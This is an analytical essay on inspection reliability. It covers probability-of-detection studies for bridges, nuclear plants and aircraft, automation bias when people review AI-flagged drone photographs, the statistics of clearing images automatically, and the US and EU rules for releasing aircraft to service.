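From 1974 to 1978, Lockheed-Georgia ran a programme for the US Air Force, nicknamed "Have Cracks, Will Travel", that evaluated inspections at the Air Force's own facilities. According to AFGROW, the programme showed that inspections needed to be more reliable. *NDE reliability and probability of detection (POD) evolution and paradigm shift* (Singh, 2014) places it among the studies that shaped the field. The a90/95 values in a 1974 compilation are not compatible with recent ones, according to AFGROW, because the analysis methods were still evolving.

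More usable figures are available for bridges. For the Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001), 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven bridges. Six of the tasks were routine inspections, in which inspectors rate the condition of the deck and the structure supporting it. Between them, the inspectors gave each element an average of four or five different ratings. The study predicted that only 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average.

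The Federal Highway Administration found that in-depth inspections, which inspectors carry out close up, did badly at finding cracks, with only 3.9% of weld inspections correctly identifying crack indications. That figure describes particular welds and should not be applied to all cracks on all bridges, but it is so low that many owners who order in-depth inspections to look for weld cracks are probably paying for inspections that miss them. Estimates of delamination, the separation of layers in a concrete deck, also varied in accuracy. Only six of 22 teams came within five percentage points of the researchers' own figure for how much of a deck had delaminated.

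Inspectors who found small defects on one bridge were more likely to find them on others. This suggests that inspectors differ in skill and that bridge owners could learn something by testing them. Only two of the states that responded to the survey said they had done even the simplest test, checking their inspectors' eyesight.

Eighteen years later, Campbell, Snyder and colleagues ran a larger test of crack detection at Purdue University, described in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (2019). They built a frame that imitated a steel highway bridge and hung cracked and uncracked pieces of girder from it, about 25 feet up. Thirty working inspectors examined the pieces from a lift, with safety harnesses and cross braces in their way, as on a real bridge.

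The painted steel had 70 cracks, from half an inch to over five inches long. The inspectors took just over four hours on average, and the best inspector found 60 cracks, or 86%. Results were much worse in the other conditions. Eleven inspectors first looked from the ground, some with binoculars, and found 4% of the cracks on average. One correctly identified five cracks but also reported 22 that did not exist. Eleven inspectors examined weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust, from close up. They found 11% of its cracks on average, and six found none. On average, only 28% of the reports on this steel were correct.

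Some of these results are probably too pessimistic. The bottom flange hid some of the cracks from anyone on the ground. On the weathering steel, rust slowly covered cracks that traffic on a real bridge would have kept fresh. The results for painted specimens could be too optimistic, because the inspectors knew they were in a test and had been told to expect any type of crack on any specimen. On a real bridge, they might examine hundreds of sound welds before reaching a crack.

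The smallest cracks on the painted steel were also mostly artificial. Of the 24 cracks up to an inch and a half long, 17 were slots that the researchers had cut at rivet holes with an electrically charged wire. The other seven were fatigue cracks, produced by repeated loading as they would be in service. If slots are easier or harder to see than fatigue cracks, the POD curve is wrong for the smallest cracks, which matter most for finding damage early.

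### Flaws that qualified examiners missed

Passing a test does not guarantee the same performance at work. In US nuclear power stations, ultrasonic examiners and their procedures must first qualify in blind trials on samples with known flaws. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022, NUREG/CR-7295), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes flaws that examiners later missed although the equipment could detect them.

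In 2018, staff at the Palisades plant found a leak in the head of the reactor vessel. It came from a tube crack that analysts had missed in eight inspections over 11 years. Their training had concentrated on cracks that start on the outside of the tube, so they tended to discount signs of one on the inside. They also compared each new set of data only with the previous set, so the crack's growth looked small every time. Nobody reviewed their work independently.

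If each of the eight inspections at Palisades had a 70% chance of finding the crack and the inspections were independent, the chance of missing it every time would be about 1 in 15,000. The crack was smaller in the early years, which explains some of the misses. But experienced examiners also attributed the signal to the shape of the part, and later analysts accepted that explanation. The Department of Defense handbook lists "Repeated inspections improve POD" (probability of detection) as a common misconception, and Palisades shows why that improvement can't be assumed.

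Better analysis would not have solved every case that Sanquist and colleagues discuss. At the North Anna plant, examiners missed five large flaws in a weld, and later modelling showed that their probes sent the sound in at 30 degrees instead of the 40 the procedure required. At the Ginna plant, staff had recorded a weld under the wrong material, so the examiners correctly followed a procedure meant for a different joint. Software would have received the same poor signals at North Anna and the same wrong instructions at Ginna.

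Sanquist and colleagues also draw on interviews with 37 examiners, who described time pressure and components that differed from the briefing. Their report collects failures but doesn't count the flaws that examiners found, so it gives no miss rate. It is more useful for identifying what a laboratory POD leaves out. In an invented example, the inspection covers the right place 98% of the time, the data are good in 95% of those cases, and the analyst then finds 90% of the flaws. The POD in service is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 84%. Replacing the analyst with perfect software would raise it only to about 93%.

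### What drones and software have to show

A fair comparison between people and machines tests both on the same specimens. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, Campbell did this at Purdue, comparing 30 hands-on inspections with drone-assisted ones, four in the field and 19 at a desk. Results varied significantly between inspectors whichever method they used, which makes sense because a person still had to spot the crack. Four field inspections are also far too few to separate the effect of the drone from the skill of the inspector.

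Automating older methods seems to bring moderate gains. For fluorescent penetrant, a glowing dye that marks surface cracks, AFGROW lists a detection capability of 0.075 to 0.100 inches (1.9 to 2.5 mm) for manual inspection and 0.060 to 0.075 inches (1.5 to 1.9 mm) for automated inspection. In this mature method, the dye makes the crack stand out, whereas a drone's camera has to detect it among dirt and scratches.

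Published tests of deep learning have often been small. Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues describe a network that removes noise from ultrasonic signals. Its developers trained it on 3,825 signals and tested it on 2,100 others, where it improved defect classification by 1% to 10%, depending on the type of defect. Another noise-removal network had 500 signals for training and 100 for testing. Even if software classified 2,100 unrelated signals without a mistake, this would show only that its error rate was probably below 1 in 700. Those networks date from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better, but showing this would take just as many test cases.

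### Why accuracy on images is not a POD

Developers of inspection software often report accuracy, the share of images that the software labels correctly. If 20 images in 1,000 show a defect, software that labels every image clean is 98% accurate but has a probability of detection (POD) of zero. Recall, the share of defective images that the software flags, avoids this problem and more closely resembles a POD, but it can still mislead in several ways.

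Counting the same defect many times overstates how reliably a system finds defects. Suppose a drone takes 20 photographs of each of 15 cracks, and the software flags all 300. If these were 300 separate cracks, the result would show with 95% confidence that the probability of detection (POD) is at least about 99%. With 15 cracks, it shows only that the POD is at least about 82%. Shuffling the photographs before dividing them into training and test sets can inflate the result further, because the software may recognise cracks from its training photographs. All the photographs of one crack, and preferably of one aircraft, should go in the same set.

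Many image collections also don't record the physical size of the damage. A dent may be marked with a box in pixels, but nobody has measured the dent itself. Without physical sizes, researchers cannot plot detection rate against damage size or tell how large a crack can grow before the software reliably finds it. The smallest size that a company advertises, such as Jet Aviation's 1 mm², does not provide this information unless the company also gives a detection rate and a false-call rate.

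Overall recall can hide failures on rare types of damage. If a test set contains 900 dents and 100 cracks, software that finds every dent and no cracks has a recall of 90%, but it is useless to an owner worried about fatigue cracks. Dangerous cracks are rare in service because maintenance aims to prevent them, so the defects that matter most usually have the fewest images.

Developers can fill the gap with simulated flaws. Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues describe a network that separates overlapping ultrasonic echoes. Its developers trained it on 2,000 signals simulated with a computer model of a part containing a defect, then tried it on real measurements. Training on simulated signals is reasonable if the software is then tested on real ones. If the test signals are also simulated, the result mainly shows that the software has learned how the simulator represents cracks.

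### How many clean images it takes

Automatic clearance needs a different kind of evidence from a POD test, because the question is how often an image that the software has cleared contains a defect. Suppose people independently check n cleared images and find no defects. If the true rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

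p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the clearance limits from the cost examples.

| Clearance limit | Clean images needed | Airliner inspections at 600 photographs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 90,000 | 270,000 | 450 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5,000 |
| 1 in 6 million | 18 million | 30,000 |

Checking 3 million images at $0.70 each would cost about $2.1 million. A large airline could afford that if it planned to clear many more images later, but it would be poor value for an operator with ten aircraft.

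The real requirement is probably higher. If the people checking the images find only 70% of defects, they need about 4.3 million clean images to support the same limit. If they find one defect among the cleared images, the total for a perfect check rises from 3 million to about 4.7 million. The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but 600 photographs of one aircraft share the same paint, dirt and lighting. If some cracks are invisible in photographs, people will miss them too, however many photographs they check, so at least part of the sample needs a hands-on inspection.

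The count starts again after a major change to the software, because the old version's results reveal little about errors the new version might make. The owner can run the new version on the old images, which is much cheaper than collecting more. But if the developers use those images to improve the software, the images no longer provide an independent test.

### Cheaper evidence

Most of those 3 million images show no defects. If one in 1,000 shows a defect, they include about 3,000 defects, and the software has to flag every one for its cleared images to be free of defects. A quicker test is to show the software 3,000 different defects without waiting for them to turn up in service. If it finds them all, its miss rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Multiplying this by the 1 in 1,000 chance that a photograph shows a defect gives the limit of one in a million.

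The shortcut works only if the 3,000 resemble the defects that occur in service. Engineers can seed an aircraft or a test panel with real or artificial damage, which at least tests the camera, lighting and software together. But making thousands of realistic cracks is expensive, and cheap substitutes may be unusually easy to see. Some of the ultrasonic capabilities that engineers quote were measured on flat-bottomed holes drilled into metal, which have a cleaner shape than most natural flaws.

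Simulated flaws cost less and can vary in size, angle and position. The Department of Defense handbook includes a section on model-assisted probability of detection (POD), which combines physical tests with calculations. This method is more convincing for ultrasound than for photographs, because physics can be used to predict how a crack of a given shape reflects sound, whereas the difficulty in a photograph may come from an oil stain or a badly matched patch of paint. A simulation also includes only the kinds of damage its designers thought of.

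Service records can help fill gaps left by tests because they cover real cracks found under real working conditions. In *Airframe Inspection Reliability Using Field Inspection Data*, Heida and Grooteman describe combining crack growth data with maintenance records from the Dutch air force's F-16s, which include the number of cracks at each inspection point and the length of the largest. In principle, an analyst can use such data to estimate the size of cracks that earlier inspections missed. If an inspector finds an 8 mm crack and the growth data put it at 5 mm during the previous inspection, that inspection missed a 5 mm crack. However, growth rates are uncertain, and the records omit cracks that are never found.

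Perhaps the most practical remedy is to give the software a narrower task. An owner could let it clear only photographs of secondary panels, where a miss costs $10,000 instead of $1 million. The limit is then 1 in 10,000, and 30,000 clean images are enough. But a photograph of a secondary panel may also show something outside the task, such as fluid leaking from a more important part behind it. The software therefore needs a reliable way to flag anything unusual, which must also be tested.

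### Testing against current practice

An owner may object that human inspectors never had to prove a rate of one in a million. Equivalence testing addresses this objection by checking whether the new method performs about as well as the old one. Japan Airlines' comparison of drone images with conventional inspections could provide data for such a test.

The owner first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable drop in detection rate, and then has both methods inspect the same kinds of defects. With a margin of five percentage points, the new method passes if the upper 95% confidence limit for its shortfall is below five points. This is a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test would also reject a method for being much better, which few owners would want.

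A trial that finds no statistically significant difference between two inspection methods does not show that they are equally reliable. If inspectors find seven cracks out of ten and a drone finds five out of another ten, the difference is not significant, but only because the trial is so small. The drone could easily be 20 percentage points worse. If both methods actually find 70% of defects, a trial needs roughly 1,000 defects for each method to have an 80% chance of showing that the drone is less than five points worse. About 500 are enough if both methods inspect the same defects and disagree on only a fifth of them.

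The main objection to equivalence is that the human baseline can be very poor. Software that found 8% of the weld cracks in the Federal Highway Administration's study would have doubled the inspectors' rate but still missed 92%. The baseline also depends on which inspector is chosen. Matching the average inspector in the Purdue trial would be much easier than matching the one who found 86% of the cracks on painted steel. And if the test allows each new method to be five percentage points worse than the one it replaces, detection can fall from 70% to 55% after three replacements that all pass.

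Two methods can also have the same overall POD but miss different defects. If inspectors mostly miss short cracks and the software misses a few very long ones, replacing the inspectors with the software would seriously reduce safety even though the totals are equal. The comparison should therefore cover each important size and type of defect separately, which again requires more specimens. It should also include false calls, because otherwise software that reports almost everything as a defect could pass.

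I think a weak baseline is a good reason to add a minimum standard, rather than to give up comparing.

An owner can use crack growth to set the minimum probability of detection (POD). Suppose cracks grow slowly enough to allow three inspections before the part could fail, and the owner accepts that at most 1% of cracks may escape all three. If the inspections are independent, each needs a POD of about 79%. If a drone and human inspectors both have a POD of 70%, the drone would pass the equivalence test, but both would fail the minimum standard. A fourth inspection in the same period would bring either of them within the 1% limit, since 0.3^4 is about 0.8%, but only if all four inspections are independent.

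## Choosing how people review the machine's findings

If inspections fall short of a minimum standard, the owner can inspect more often or have both a person and software examine the same photographs. Using both helps only if each finds defects the other misses, which depends partly on when the person sees the software's output.

Errors in reviewing data are hard to correct afterwards. Bertovic (2018), in *Assessing and Treating Risks in Mechanised NDT*, asked experts at two companies that plan to store spent nuclear fuel, one Swedish and one Finnish, what could go wrong when machines scan the storage canisters and people evaluate the data. The experts listed 68 possible failures in collecting data with ultrasound and 90 in evaluating data from four test methods, so the totals aren't comparable. Her more persuasive reason for concentrating on evaluation is that an evaluator may notice a bad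 scan, but if they overlook a defect in a good one, there may be no later step to catch it.

### Five ways to share the work

In the earlier airliner example, a reviewer who checks all 600 photographs at 25 seconds each takes a little over four hours and finds 70% of defects. Suppose the software finds 80% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of the clean photographs, about 30 per aircraft (invented figures).

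| Arrangement | Photographs a person examines | Errors it catches | Errors it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided review: a person examines everything without software | 600 | None, unless a second person checks | Misses from fatigue and boredom |
| Software first: software marks the photographs before the person sees them | 600 | Many of the person's misses and some of the software's | The person accepts false markings and searches unmarked areas less carefully |
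| Software second: the person records a judgement, then sees the software's | 600, plus about 30 second looks | Most of the person's misses that the software finds | The person wrongly drops a finding, or adds a false one, after seeing the output |
| Screening: software clears the easy photographs and a person examines the rest | About 30 | The software's false calls | Nobody sees a defect in a cleared photograph |
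| Sample audit: software decides on everything and a person checks 5% of the cleared photographs | About 30 | Repeated mistakes, but few individual ones | Most misses and all false calls go straight into the report |

Having the machine mark photographs first may speed up the reviewer, but it doesn't reduce the number a person must examine. Only screening and sample audits do that, and both let the machine clear some photographs without human review.

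### What a second check adds

If the software and the person miss defects independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, so together they find 94%. Independence here means that the person finds 70% of the defects the software missed, the same share as of any other defects. Without that assumption, the formula is

joint detection = m × a + (1 − m) × c

where m is the software's detection rate, a is the share of its correct findings that the person accepts, and c is the share of its misses that the person finds. Suppose the person accepts every correct finding but catches only 36% of the misses, the share in a small trial described below. Joint detection is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.36, or about 87%. The pair now misses 13% of defects instead of 6%, although neither has become worse when working alone.

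Rejecting correct findings does even more harm. If the person also dismisses one in ten of them, the joint detection rate falls to 79%, slightly below the rate for the software alone.

A good inspector can also find fewer defects with weak software than without it. If the software's markings reduce c to 36%, the software must find at least 53% of defects for the two together to match the 70% that the inspector would find alone.

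### Drone photographs against conventional inspection

The 36% figure comes from *Autonomous Drone Assisted Aircraft Inspections* (Mighty, 2023), an MIT master's thesis based on a project at Boeing. It is an early test of the whole process, from the drone's flight to the inspector's report. Mighty began without any damage-detection software. On each of two aircraft, one inspector worked conventionally and another reviewed drone photographs.

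| | Found from drone photographs | Found by conventional inspection | Defects on either list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First aircraft | 21 | 13 | 23 |
| Second aircraft | 10 | 16 | 19 |

The drone's extra findings on the first aircraft were on the tail fin and the top of the fuselage, which people can reach only with lifts. The second aircraft was dirty, and reviewers at a screen can't touch a mark to tell a scratch from residue, as an inspector in the hangar can. The reviewers also had very little training in the new process. Photographs showed sealant problems and wear around rivets well, but reviewers had trouble spotting missing or badly fitted fasteners and covers, partly because of the camera angles.

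Nobody established independently what damage the aircraft had. The totals combine the two inspectors' lists, so they leave out any defect that both missed and count any false call as a defect. A fairer estimate is the share of defects on the conventional list that the drone reviewer also found. This was 11 of 13, or 85%, for the first aircraft and 7 of 16, or 44%, for the second.

The thesis concludes that drone photographs led to more finds than conventional inspection. But the totals across both aircraft were close, at 31 to 29, and each method led to more finds on one of the aircraft, so the test cannot show which method is better.

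On the second aircraft, inspection with the drone took 7.61 hours of labour, 68% less than the 23.94 hours that eight task cards allowed for conventional inspection. The 23.94 hours are the standard times printed on the cards, not the time inspectors actually took that day. The drone reviewer also found only 10 defects on this aircraft, against 16. The saving would have been smaller if the reviewer had needed to return to the aircraft to check doubtful marks.

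Flying took most of the 7.61 hours of labour. A pilot and a safety operator each spent 2.73 hours collecting 335 photographs together, and one inspector then reviewed them in 2.15 hours, about 23 seconds per photograph. Software that cleared every photograph automatically would have saved at most 28% of the labour.

### Two inspectors and a grid of warnings

Mighty then added software trained on 2,000 inspection images and ran it on the photographs of the first aircraft. The software laid a grid over each photograph and coloured a square yellow if its confidence score for a defect was above 50%, or red if it was above 75%. Two more inspectors, experienced but new to this kind of software, reviewed the marked photographs.

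| | Inspector 1 | Inspector 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives the inspector rejected | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Software misses the inspector found | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 14 (36%) |

The thesis gives the last figure as 33%, but 5 of 14 is 36%.

The inspectors said they had doubts about some of the marked areas but assumed the software had found something. They were unfamiliar with the idea of a false positive. Some of the false markings followed lines where the paint changed colour, because most of the training images showed aircraft of a single colour. The grid sometimes covered the small damage the inspectors were looking for.

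Mighty attributes the inspectors' misses to bias towards the software. The reviewer who saw the same photographs without markings missed only two of the 23 defects, which counts against the explanation that the seven defects the software missed were just hard to see. If those seven were all among the 23, that reviewer must have found at least five of them, while the inspectors who had the software's help found two and three.

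This is still very little evidence. The comparison is between one person and two others, and the list of 23 includes the unaided reviewer's own finds. Even if the 14 chances to correct a miss had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 65%. They weren't independent, because both inspectors were looking for the same seven defects. The counts are also puzzling, because the software's 20 real findings (28 minus eight false ones) and the seven defects it missed add up to 27, four more than the original list. An owner could use 36% as a warning figure in a calculation like the one above, but not as an estimate of how its own inspectors would perform.

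### Automation bias in larger experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, including its errors and omissions, over one's own judgement. Bertović's dissertation, *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (2016), summarises several experiments on it. In one from 2004, experienced readers examined the same 60 mammograms with or without software. Of the 30 cancers, the software marked 10 correctly, marked 11 in the wrong place and missed 9. Readers who used the software found significantly fewer of the cancers it had missed or misplaced than readers who worked alone. Since the images were the same, the difficulty of the cancers can't explain the difference.

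In a 1999 flight simulation, participants with an automated aid had a detection rate of 59%, compared with 97% for those without one. The participants were not pilots, but professional skill may offer little protection. In a separate study of professional pilots, those with more experience were less likely to notice a problem the aid had failed to report.

Bertović also ran an experiment closer to inspection. She gave 68 trainees in nondestructive testing a set of eddy current images of a weld and a report that software had supposedly produced. The images contained 36 indications, the signals that inspectors look for. She had planted seven errors in the report: three misses, two false alarms and two wrong sizes.

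Every trainee accepted at least one of the errors. On average they accepted 1.75 of the three misses, so they caught about 42%, close to the thesis's 36%. They also accepted about half of the false alarms. Their checking raised the detection rate from 91% to 94% but lowered the share of indications sized correctly from 94% to 86%, because many trainees changed sizes that had been right. Size can decide whether a part passes, so a review that improves detection may still lead to worse decisions about parts.

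Trainees who accepted two or three of the misses had zoomed in on fewer indications, which suggests they checked less. But no group worked without the report, so the experiment doesn't show whether trainees would have found more without it. The trainees also had only about half an hour of training in the task.

Half of the trainees read that the software was "almost always correct" and the other half that it was "not always correct". The wording made no significant difference to how they rated its performance afterwards, so a warning in the manual is unlikely to be enough. Experiencing the software's mistakes may help more. Trainees who caught an error early went on to accept an average of 2.9 of the seven errors, compared with 4.1 for the others. But careful people probably catch errors early anyway, so this result justifies testing training that includes such mistakes but doesn't prove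 that it works.

People can also trust software too little. In studies of military target detection that Bertović cites, between 55% and 84% of participants underused an aid after seeing it fail. Under the cost rule, an owner should often set a low reporting threshold, but inspectors will then see many false calls. If they start dismissing real findings too, the extra sensitivity is wasted.

### Searching for something that is almost never there

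All these trials contained far more defects than inspectors see at work. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the trainees' seven images contained 36 indications. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a defect and each airliner is photographed 600 times, more than half of the airliners will have no defect in any of their photographs.

Staying vigilant is harder when defects are rare, because reviewers seldom find anything. A reviewer who has looked at 2,000 clean photographs tends to spend less time on the next one. Rarity also changes what a doubtful mark means, as it does with the software's scores. If a dark line is 30 times as likely to appear on cracked metal as on sound metal, the chance that it marks a crack is 97% in a test where half the photographs show cracks, but only about 3% in service, where one in 1,000 does. In service, a reviewer who calls every such line a scratch will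 be right about 97% of the time and learn to keep doing so, even though a 3% chance of a crack is above the 2% reporting threshold in the earlier cost example.

Better software makes this problem worse for whoever has to catch its misses. If the software finds 80% of defects, a reviewer has to examine 5,000 photographs, which takes about 35 hours, for each defect it missed. If it finds 99%, the reviewer has to examine 100,000 photographs, which takes almost 700 hours. The reviewer also regularly sees the software's correct findings but hardly ever learns about a miss, so the software can seem more reliable than it is.

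Screen work adds to the fatigue. Mighty points out that inspectors in a hangar rest their eyes as they walk to the next section or wait for a lift, whereas a reviewer may face 500 to 1,500 images in a row. At 25 seconds each, 1,500 images take more than ten hours. An owner can split the images into short sessions and add photographs of known defects, which give reviewers something to find and let the owner measure how well they are doing. Someone has to remove these planted defects before they reach the aircraft's records.

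### Boxes, heatmaps and watching the inspector

Designers can also change how software presents its findings. In 2020, Van Dam, Krasner and Gabbard tested this at Virginia Tech in *Augmented Reality for Infrastructure Inspection with Semi-autonomous Aerial Systems*. Their 28 participants wore a virtual reality headset and searched a simulated bridge from a drone's point of view, sometimes with imperfect cues. Participants found significantly more targets when the cue was a box around the target, or only the box's corners, but not when it outlined the target's shape. Average misses were lower with cues, but not significantly. Participants raised more false alarms when the targets were easy to see than when they were faint. The researchers recommend reserving cues for searches that are difficult or where a miss is serious, and most inspections of valuable structures meet both conditions.

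A box shows where the software found something but not why. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's verdict, so a person can see if it was reacting to a crack or a reflection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), Senoner and colleagues compared heatmaps with verdicts alone in an electronics factory, where workers made 9,600 assessments of whether products had defects. Workers who had heatmaps did better. The experiment took place at Siemens, according to the researchers' 2023 article for the World Economic Forum. The result is encouraging because the participants were doing their own kind of work. But both groups had the software's help from the start, so the experiment can't show whether either would have done better by judging the products before seeing its output.

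Heatmaps can be wrong as well. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* reports two experiments in which people looked for faulty bars in a simulated chocolate factory. They always saw the software's verdict, and for half of the experiment they also saw highlights justifying it. The highlights made people faster, but their effect on errors depended heavily on how accurate the verdicts and highlights were. An owner should therefore test heatmaps on photographs the software gets wrong before adopting them, because an average over mostly correct verdicts could hide the harm.

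People may need to search differently when software helps them. In *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, Dalilian and Nembhard (2024) studied this at the University of Iowa, using a simulated drone inspection that participants did either without software or with software that was 80% accurate. They used behavioural and biometric data to identify the gaze and scanning patterns that went with missed information in each condition. Alertness and the intensity of mental effort also affected performance. Inspectors who switch to assisted review may therefore need training in how to search as well as in how to operate the software. The proportion of the software's errors that were misses rather than false calls would also matter.

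A related Iowa dissertation, *Empirical investigation of biometric and behavioral indicators of human performance* (2024), proposes a monitor that would use an inspector's brain activity, eye movements and use of the drone controls to detect when the inspector is likely to miss a crack. It could send doubtful photographs to a second reviewer. But its software would also need to be validated, and many inspectors would object to wearing electrodes through a four-hour review.

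### Showing the software's output second

Mighty recommends a simpler remedy, in which the inspector examines each raw photograph and marks any damage before seeing the software's markings. The inspector then compares the two sets of markings and certifies the findings before moving on to the next photograph. In the airliner example, this adds about 30 repeat looks, or 13 minutes, to a review of just over four hours.

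Mighty did not test this order, but it addresses the cause suggested by the mammogram study, because the software can't influence a search the person has already finished. The owner also gets a record of what each person found unaided, and can use it to calculate c for its own inspectors instead of using someone else's figure of 36%. This is probably the best of the five arrangements for a valuable asset, where a miss costs far more than a few minutes of an inspector's time.

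Inspectors might put in less effort if they know software will check their work. Psychologists call this social loafing when it happens in a group. Bertović looked for it in pairs of human inspectors. Participants did as well when they believed somebody would repeat their evaluation as when they believed they were working alone. In a second experiment, 55 participants checked an earlier inspector's results, and some were told that this inspector was very experienced. Bertović expected that group to check less carefully, but both groups improved on the results they received.

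That second result probably has more to do with the earlier inspector, whose work contained 13 errors, so participants could see that they needed to be careful. They might have become careless if the earlier inspector had made only one error in 1,000 results, which is closer to how good software performs. Bertović recommends that a second inspector should know neither the first one's findings nor who the first inspector was. In a 1986 survey she cites, 66% of inspectors thought they were unlikely to find something a colleague had missed.

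Owners also need a rule for disagreements between inspectors and the software. If inspectors can drop their own findings because the software left a photograph unmarked, they can miss the same defects it did. It is safer to keep every finding from either one until somebody records a reason for dismissing it, and to go back to the structure if the photograph can't settle the question. This would produce more false calls, so it suits parts where missing a defect would be much worse than making an unnecessary return visit.

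### Letting software remove the easy images

Screening saves the most time, but a defect is found only if the software passes it on and the reviewer then notices it. If the software passes on 240 of the 600 photographs, containing 98% of the defects, a reviewer who notices 70% of the defects they see will find 69% of all defects in 100 minutes. Reviewing all 600 photographs would take the same person just over four hours and find 70%. For many secondary parts, the time saved is worth the small loss in detection. If the software passes on only 80% of the defects, the same reviewer finds 56% overall.

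A more elaborate version uses two programs and sends a person only the cases on which the programs disagree. Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues (2025) include it as one of three levels of automation in *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*. They worked at the University of Strathclyde with the aircraft manufacturer Spirit AeroSystems, and scanned two carbon fibre samples with an ultrasonic probe on a robot arm. The samples contained 36 artificial defects, mostly small plastic inserts between the layers.

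| Level | The person's part | Result on 36 defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator assistance | Examines all the data, with software's suggestions | One program found all 36 with 4 false calls; the other missed 3 and made 7 |
| 2, partial automation | Examines only the areas where the two programs disagree | The programs agreed on 33; the other 3 were among 14 areas left for a person |
| 3, high automation | Supervises while a third program settles disagreements | Found all 36 with no false calls, in about two and a half minutes |

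At Level 2, a person reviews 14 small areas instead of two complete scans. Tunukovic and colleagues say that manually analysing a sample about twice the size usually takes 40 minutes, plus an hour or more if there are defects. They rate the risk as low at Level 1, medium at Level 2 and high at Level 3, based on judgement rather than measurement. No inspectors took part in the study, so the results for Levels 1 and 2 don't account for reviewers' mistakes.

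The combination found all 36 defects, but this only shows with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 8% of defects like these. It doesn't show how the programs would handle natural damage such as porosity, which the researchers leave for future work.

The larger concern is that both programs can be wrong in the same way, because nobody looks at an area that both mark as clean. The developers trained the programs separately, but both use data from which the same earlier step has removed the echo from the back of the panel. A defect very close to the back can disappear along with that echo. One program missed two defects there, and a person would have seen them only because the other program found them. If the earlier step had removed slightly more of the signal, both programs might have missed them. The third program examines data that still include the back wall, but at Level 3 only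 where the first two disagree. Before counting two programs as two checks, an owner should therefore trace which steps they share, including the sensor, the angle and the data preparation.

### Auditing a sample

Auditing a sample of the photographs the software has cleared is unlikely to find a missed defect on the aircraft being inspected. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a defect and the software finds 80% of defects, about one cleared photograph in 5,000 shows a defect. A 5% sample is about 29 cleared photographs per aircraft, so it would include a missed defect on about one aircraft in 175. A reviewer who finds 70% of the defects in the sample would find one on about one aircraft in 250.

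The audit can reveal a software fault that affects many photographs, such as a failure to recognise damage on a new colour of paint. The owner will find such a fault sooner if the sample includes extra photographs of critical parts and extra photographs that the software only just cleared. Part of the sample still has to be random, because otherwise the owner can't estimate the miss rate for the whole fleet. The auditor also shouldn't know which photographs the software cleared, because people expect cleared photographs to show no damage. The owner should therefore mix in some photographs that the software flagged and some with known defects.

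## Who may clear a civil aircraft to fly

A person has to sign before an aircraft flies again, however the airline divides the review between people and software. In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, *Operation after maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, or alteration* forbids anyone to operate an aircraft after maintenance until an authorised person has approved its return to service. US rules count inspection as maintenance. *Persons authorized to approve aircraft, airframes, aircraft engines, propellers, appliances* gives the authority to approve to certified mechanics, holders of an inspection authorization and certified repair stations, among others.

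Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), an airline's release must certify more than this, namely that no known condition makes the airplane unairworthy and that, as far as the work performed is concerned, the aircraft is in condition for safe operation. An authorised mechanic or repairman signs the release, and the airline's manual can make the signature alone count as the whole statement.

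If software wrongly clears a photograph of a crack and nobody else looks at it, the mechanic doesn't know about the crack and can still certify "no known condition" in good faith. But the certification also requires that an authorised person has inspected every item that needs inspection, which is harder to reconcile with automatic clearance. eCFR's *General privileges and limitations* allows a certified mechanic to supervise maintenance as well as perform it, so an airline could argue that the mechanic supervises the software. That argument is weak if the mechanic never sees the photographs the software clears.

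European rules work similarly. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explained that the rules divide maintenance into tasks, that people sign off each finished task, and that an aircraft returns to service only when a person explicitly releases it. The rules already cover test equipment and software tools, and EASA thinks they could cover equipment that contains AI.

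In both systems, a drone counts as equipment and can't hold a mechanic's certificate. It can replace the lift that takes an inspector up to the tail, but the authority then has to decide whether the inspector can see enough in the photographs to sign.

### Two routes to approval

In Aviation Week's 2025 article *Aircraft Inspections With Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution*, Donecle chief executive Matthieu Claybrough described two ways to get permission to use a drone for inspections. An operator can add the drone to its own maintenance manual, submit the change to its national authority and prove that the new method is equivalent to traditional inspection. Alternatively, the aircraft's manufacturer can test the drone and list it in the maintenance manual as another way to do a particular task.

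The operator's route can cover a mixed fleet all at once. Jet Aviation in Switzerland has approval for general visual inspections and lightning inspections on every aircraft it handles, which come from at least six manufacturers. Under the other route, each manufacturer would have had to run its own tests, typically for one task or one aircraft type at a time. But a competitor can't use Jet Aviation's approval and would have to collect its own evidence.

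A manufacturer's listing takes longer, but every operator of that aircraft worldwide can use it as soon as it appears. By 2025 Airbus had approved drones from Donecle and its competitor Mainblades, and Boeing had recently added them to the 737 manual.

Claybrough sees few practical differences between the two versions of a task, apart from responsibility and insurance. If a drone's photographs regularly fail to show burns on dark paint, an airline that used its own approval carries more of the responsibility, because it had assured its authority that the photographs were good enough. If the airline followed the manufacturer's task, more of the responsibility falls on the manufacturer. An airline with both approvals can choose which to use. In either case, a mechanic signs the release, and the airline has to make sure its staff carry out the task properly.

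Dejan Borota, the chief executive of Mainblades, told Aviation Week that a growing number of operators want to approve drones themselves despite the extra responsibility, because they can then decide what the drones are used for and under what conditions.

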